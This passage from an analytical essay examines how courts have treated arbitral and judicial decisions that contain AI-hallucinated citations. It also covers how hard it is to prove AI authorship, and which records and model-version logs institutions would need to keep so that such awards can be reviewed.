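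A breach of procedure doesn't by itself justify annulling an award. The judge must also consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Sheehan found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The invented sources were his only legal support, so proper checking might have changed his mind. Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the decision as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

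According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, however, Jeanniot says he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he trusted and did not check. If so, he was careless about the citations but did not let a machine decide the case. Invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked the text, but much weaker evidence about who decided the case.

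The effect on the outcome is also debatable. Sheehan himself cited a genuine Court of Appeal ruling that upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract, so better research might have confirmed Jeanniot's view. But another arbitrator had reached the opposite conclusion on the same question. The annulment is easier to defend as a way to protect confidence in arbitration than as a correction of a probably wrong result.

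The judgment settles little about disclosure. Sheehan did not identify the tool or hold that Jeanniot should have told the parties about it. An arbitrator who disclosed the tool but failed to check its citations could have the award set aside in the same way. The ruling also poses little threat to a service like the AAA's, where the parties agree in advance to have an AI make a preliminary decision. It would be more useful to someone in Reyes's position, whose provider promised one version and ran another.

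Aceris Law's account of both cases, dated 5 September 2026, mentions no appeal in either, though that doesn't rule one out.

### Later rulings outside arbitration

The Supreme Court of India takes a much stricter line. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), an insolvency tribunal had relied on precedents that did not exist and on invented paragraphs attributed to real ones. An appeal tribunal had repeated the list without noticing the fabrications. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and declared that "even an iota" of such material is enough to do so, whether or not it affected the result.

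The same court later cancelled a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees because an official had cited invented cases, and it sent the matter to a different official, as Yadav reports in *Supreme Court scraps ₹425 crore penalty over fake citations, AI hallucinations*. Neither case concerned an arbitral award, which courts normally treat with more deference. Sheehan's approach of weighing the effect seems better suited to arbitration, because under the Indian rule both parties could lose a sound award over one false citation in a footnote. US courts are likely to be more tolerant than either approach, since the law professor David Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough for vacatur.

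South African courts have considered whether an award can stand when someone other than the arbitrator drafted it. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an award in 1999 as an arbitrator's trainee. The losing company discovered this from the arbitrator's bill and went to court. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistance. It treated whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment as the decisive question. In July 2026 a South African judge, Ingrid Opperman, applied similar reasoning to AI in a family case. A lower judge's ruling had contained 11 citation errors, including a case that does not exist. Opperman thought AI was the most likely explanation for the nonexistent case but made no finding that anyone had used it.

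### Proving that AI wrote the award

Direct proof of AI use is rare. APD's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Spanish judge who forgot to delete the questions to ChatGPT from a ruling, but most arbitrators will be more careful.

Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote a text proves little, because it has no record of what it wrote for other people and can only judge the style. The faults it found in the Roblox paragraph, such as awkward phrasing and redundancy, are also common in hurried human writing. Valve made much the same point, according to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The clerk also picked one odd paragraph out of 29 pages, and a different question might have produced a different answer.

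Even a fairly good detector of AI-written text would mislead a court. Suppose that AI drafts one award in ten, and that the detector flags 80% of AI-written awards and 20% of human-written ones. Out of 100 awards, it would flag 8 of the 10 written by AI and 18 of the 90 written by people, so only 31% of the flagged awards would be AI-written. A judge cannot do this calculation for ChatGPT because its error rate in detecting AI-written arbitration awards is unknown. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text, not who decided the case. It would flag an award if the arbitrator made the decision and had a model write it up, but would miss one if the arbitrator adopted a model's conclusion and wrote the award personally.

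Invented citations are much better evidence because anyone can check them in a few minutes, but newer tools that draw on verified databases should produce fewer of them. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone could detect AI use without such blatant errors. In most cases they probably couldn't, unless they had access to the arbitrator's or the provider's records.

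### Identifying and rerunning the version

The text of an award does not show exactly which version of the AI model was used. The losing party needs the provider's logs to find out, but may be unable to question the people who could explain them, because parties to an AI Arbitrator case agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses. The secrecy of deliberations may also protect an arbitrator's notes, but it is a poor reason to withhold the version number, which does not reveal the arbitrator's thinking.

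If the version is known and still available, a tester can run the case again. A different winner wouldn't justify setting aside the award, because courts don't correct wrong results, but a rerun can help show whether a proven breach mattered, which is the last step of Sheehan's test. Suppose Harbour ran Tern 3.3 instead of the promised 3.2, and a tester runs Reyes's file 20 times on each. If she wins 15 times on the old version and 4 times on the new one, she probably lost because of the switch. If she loses nearly every time on both, a court could reasonably let the award stand.

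If the developer has withdrawn the model version that made the award, rerunning the case on its successor gives poor evidence, because the successor may decide the same file differently, as in the Lemon experiment. The original outputs are better evidence, if the provider kept them. Three saved drafts that all reached the same result would show that the award was not a chance outcome, although they couldn't show what another version would have decided.

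Missing records usually help the winner, because the party attacking an award has to prove its case. Shifting the burden of proof would be unfair to a winner who had no control over the provider's files. A better solution is for the provider to promise in its rules that, whenever it can't produce the records, it will pay for a new decision by a person.

### Records a court would need

Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. A saved draft from before Jeanniot used the AI tool would have supported his account. Daily Jus' *AI and Exceeding Power* (2025) finds that the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline and the EU's AI Act both call for record-keeping when AI takes part in the reasoning. For a court to examine the complaints in this section, an institution would have to keep:

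- the developer's dated identifier for the model that performed each task, with the time of each run
- everything the model received, including the instructions, reference documents and case files in the form it read them
- every output, including drafts that nobody used, with the sampling settings
- the human reviewer's provisional view, each edit, and a note of which citations the reviewer opened and checked
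- the notices sent to the parties, their consent, and any later change of version
- the test results that the provider had on the day of the award
- the developer's written promise to keep the version available, or the results of a final set of runs before its withdrawal

The institution should store the technical log separately from the reviewer's notes. It can then give the log to both parties on request and leave a judge to decide whether anyone may see the notes. Depositing a cryptographic hash of each file with a third party on the day of the award would make it possible to check later whether anyone had altered the records.

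Three months is too short a time to keep the records, even where that is the deadline for a challenge. A court may extend the deadline, and the winner of a foreign award has three years to ask a US court to confirm it. Keeping the records for at least three years would cover most cases, and text files cost very little to store. Confidentiality is a more serious concern because the files contain details of private disputes, so the institution should encrypt them and delete them on a fixed date unless a case is pending.
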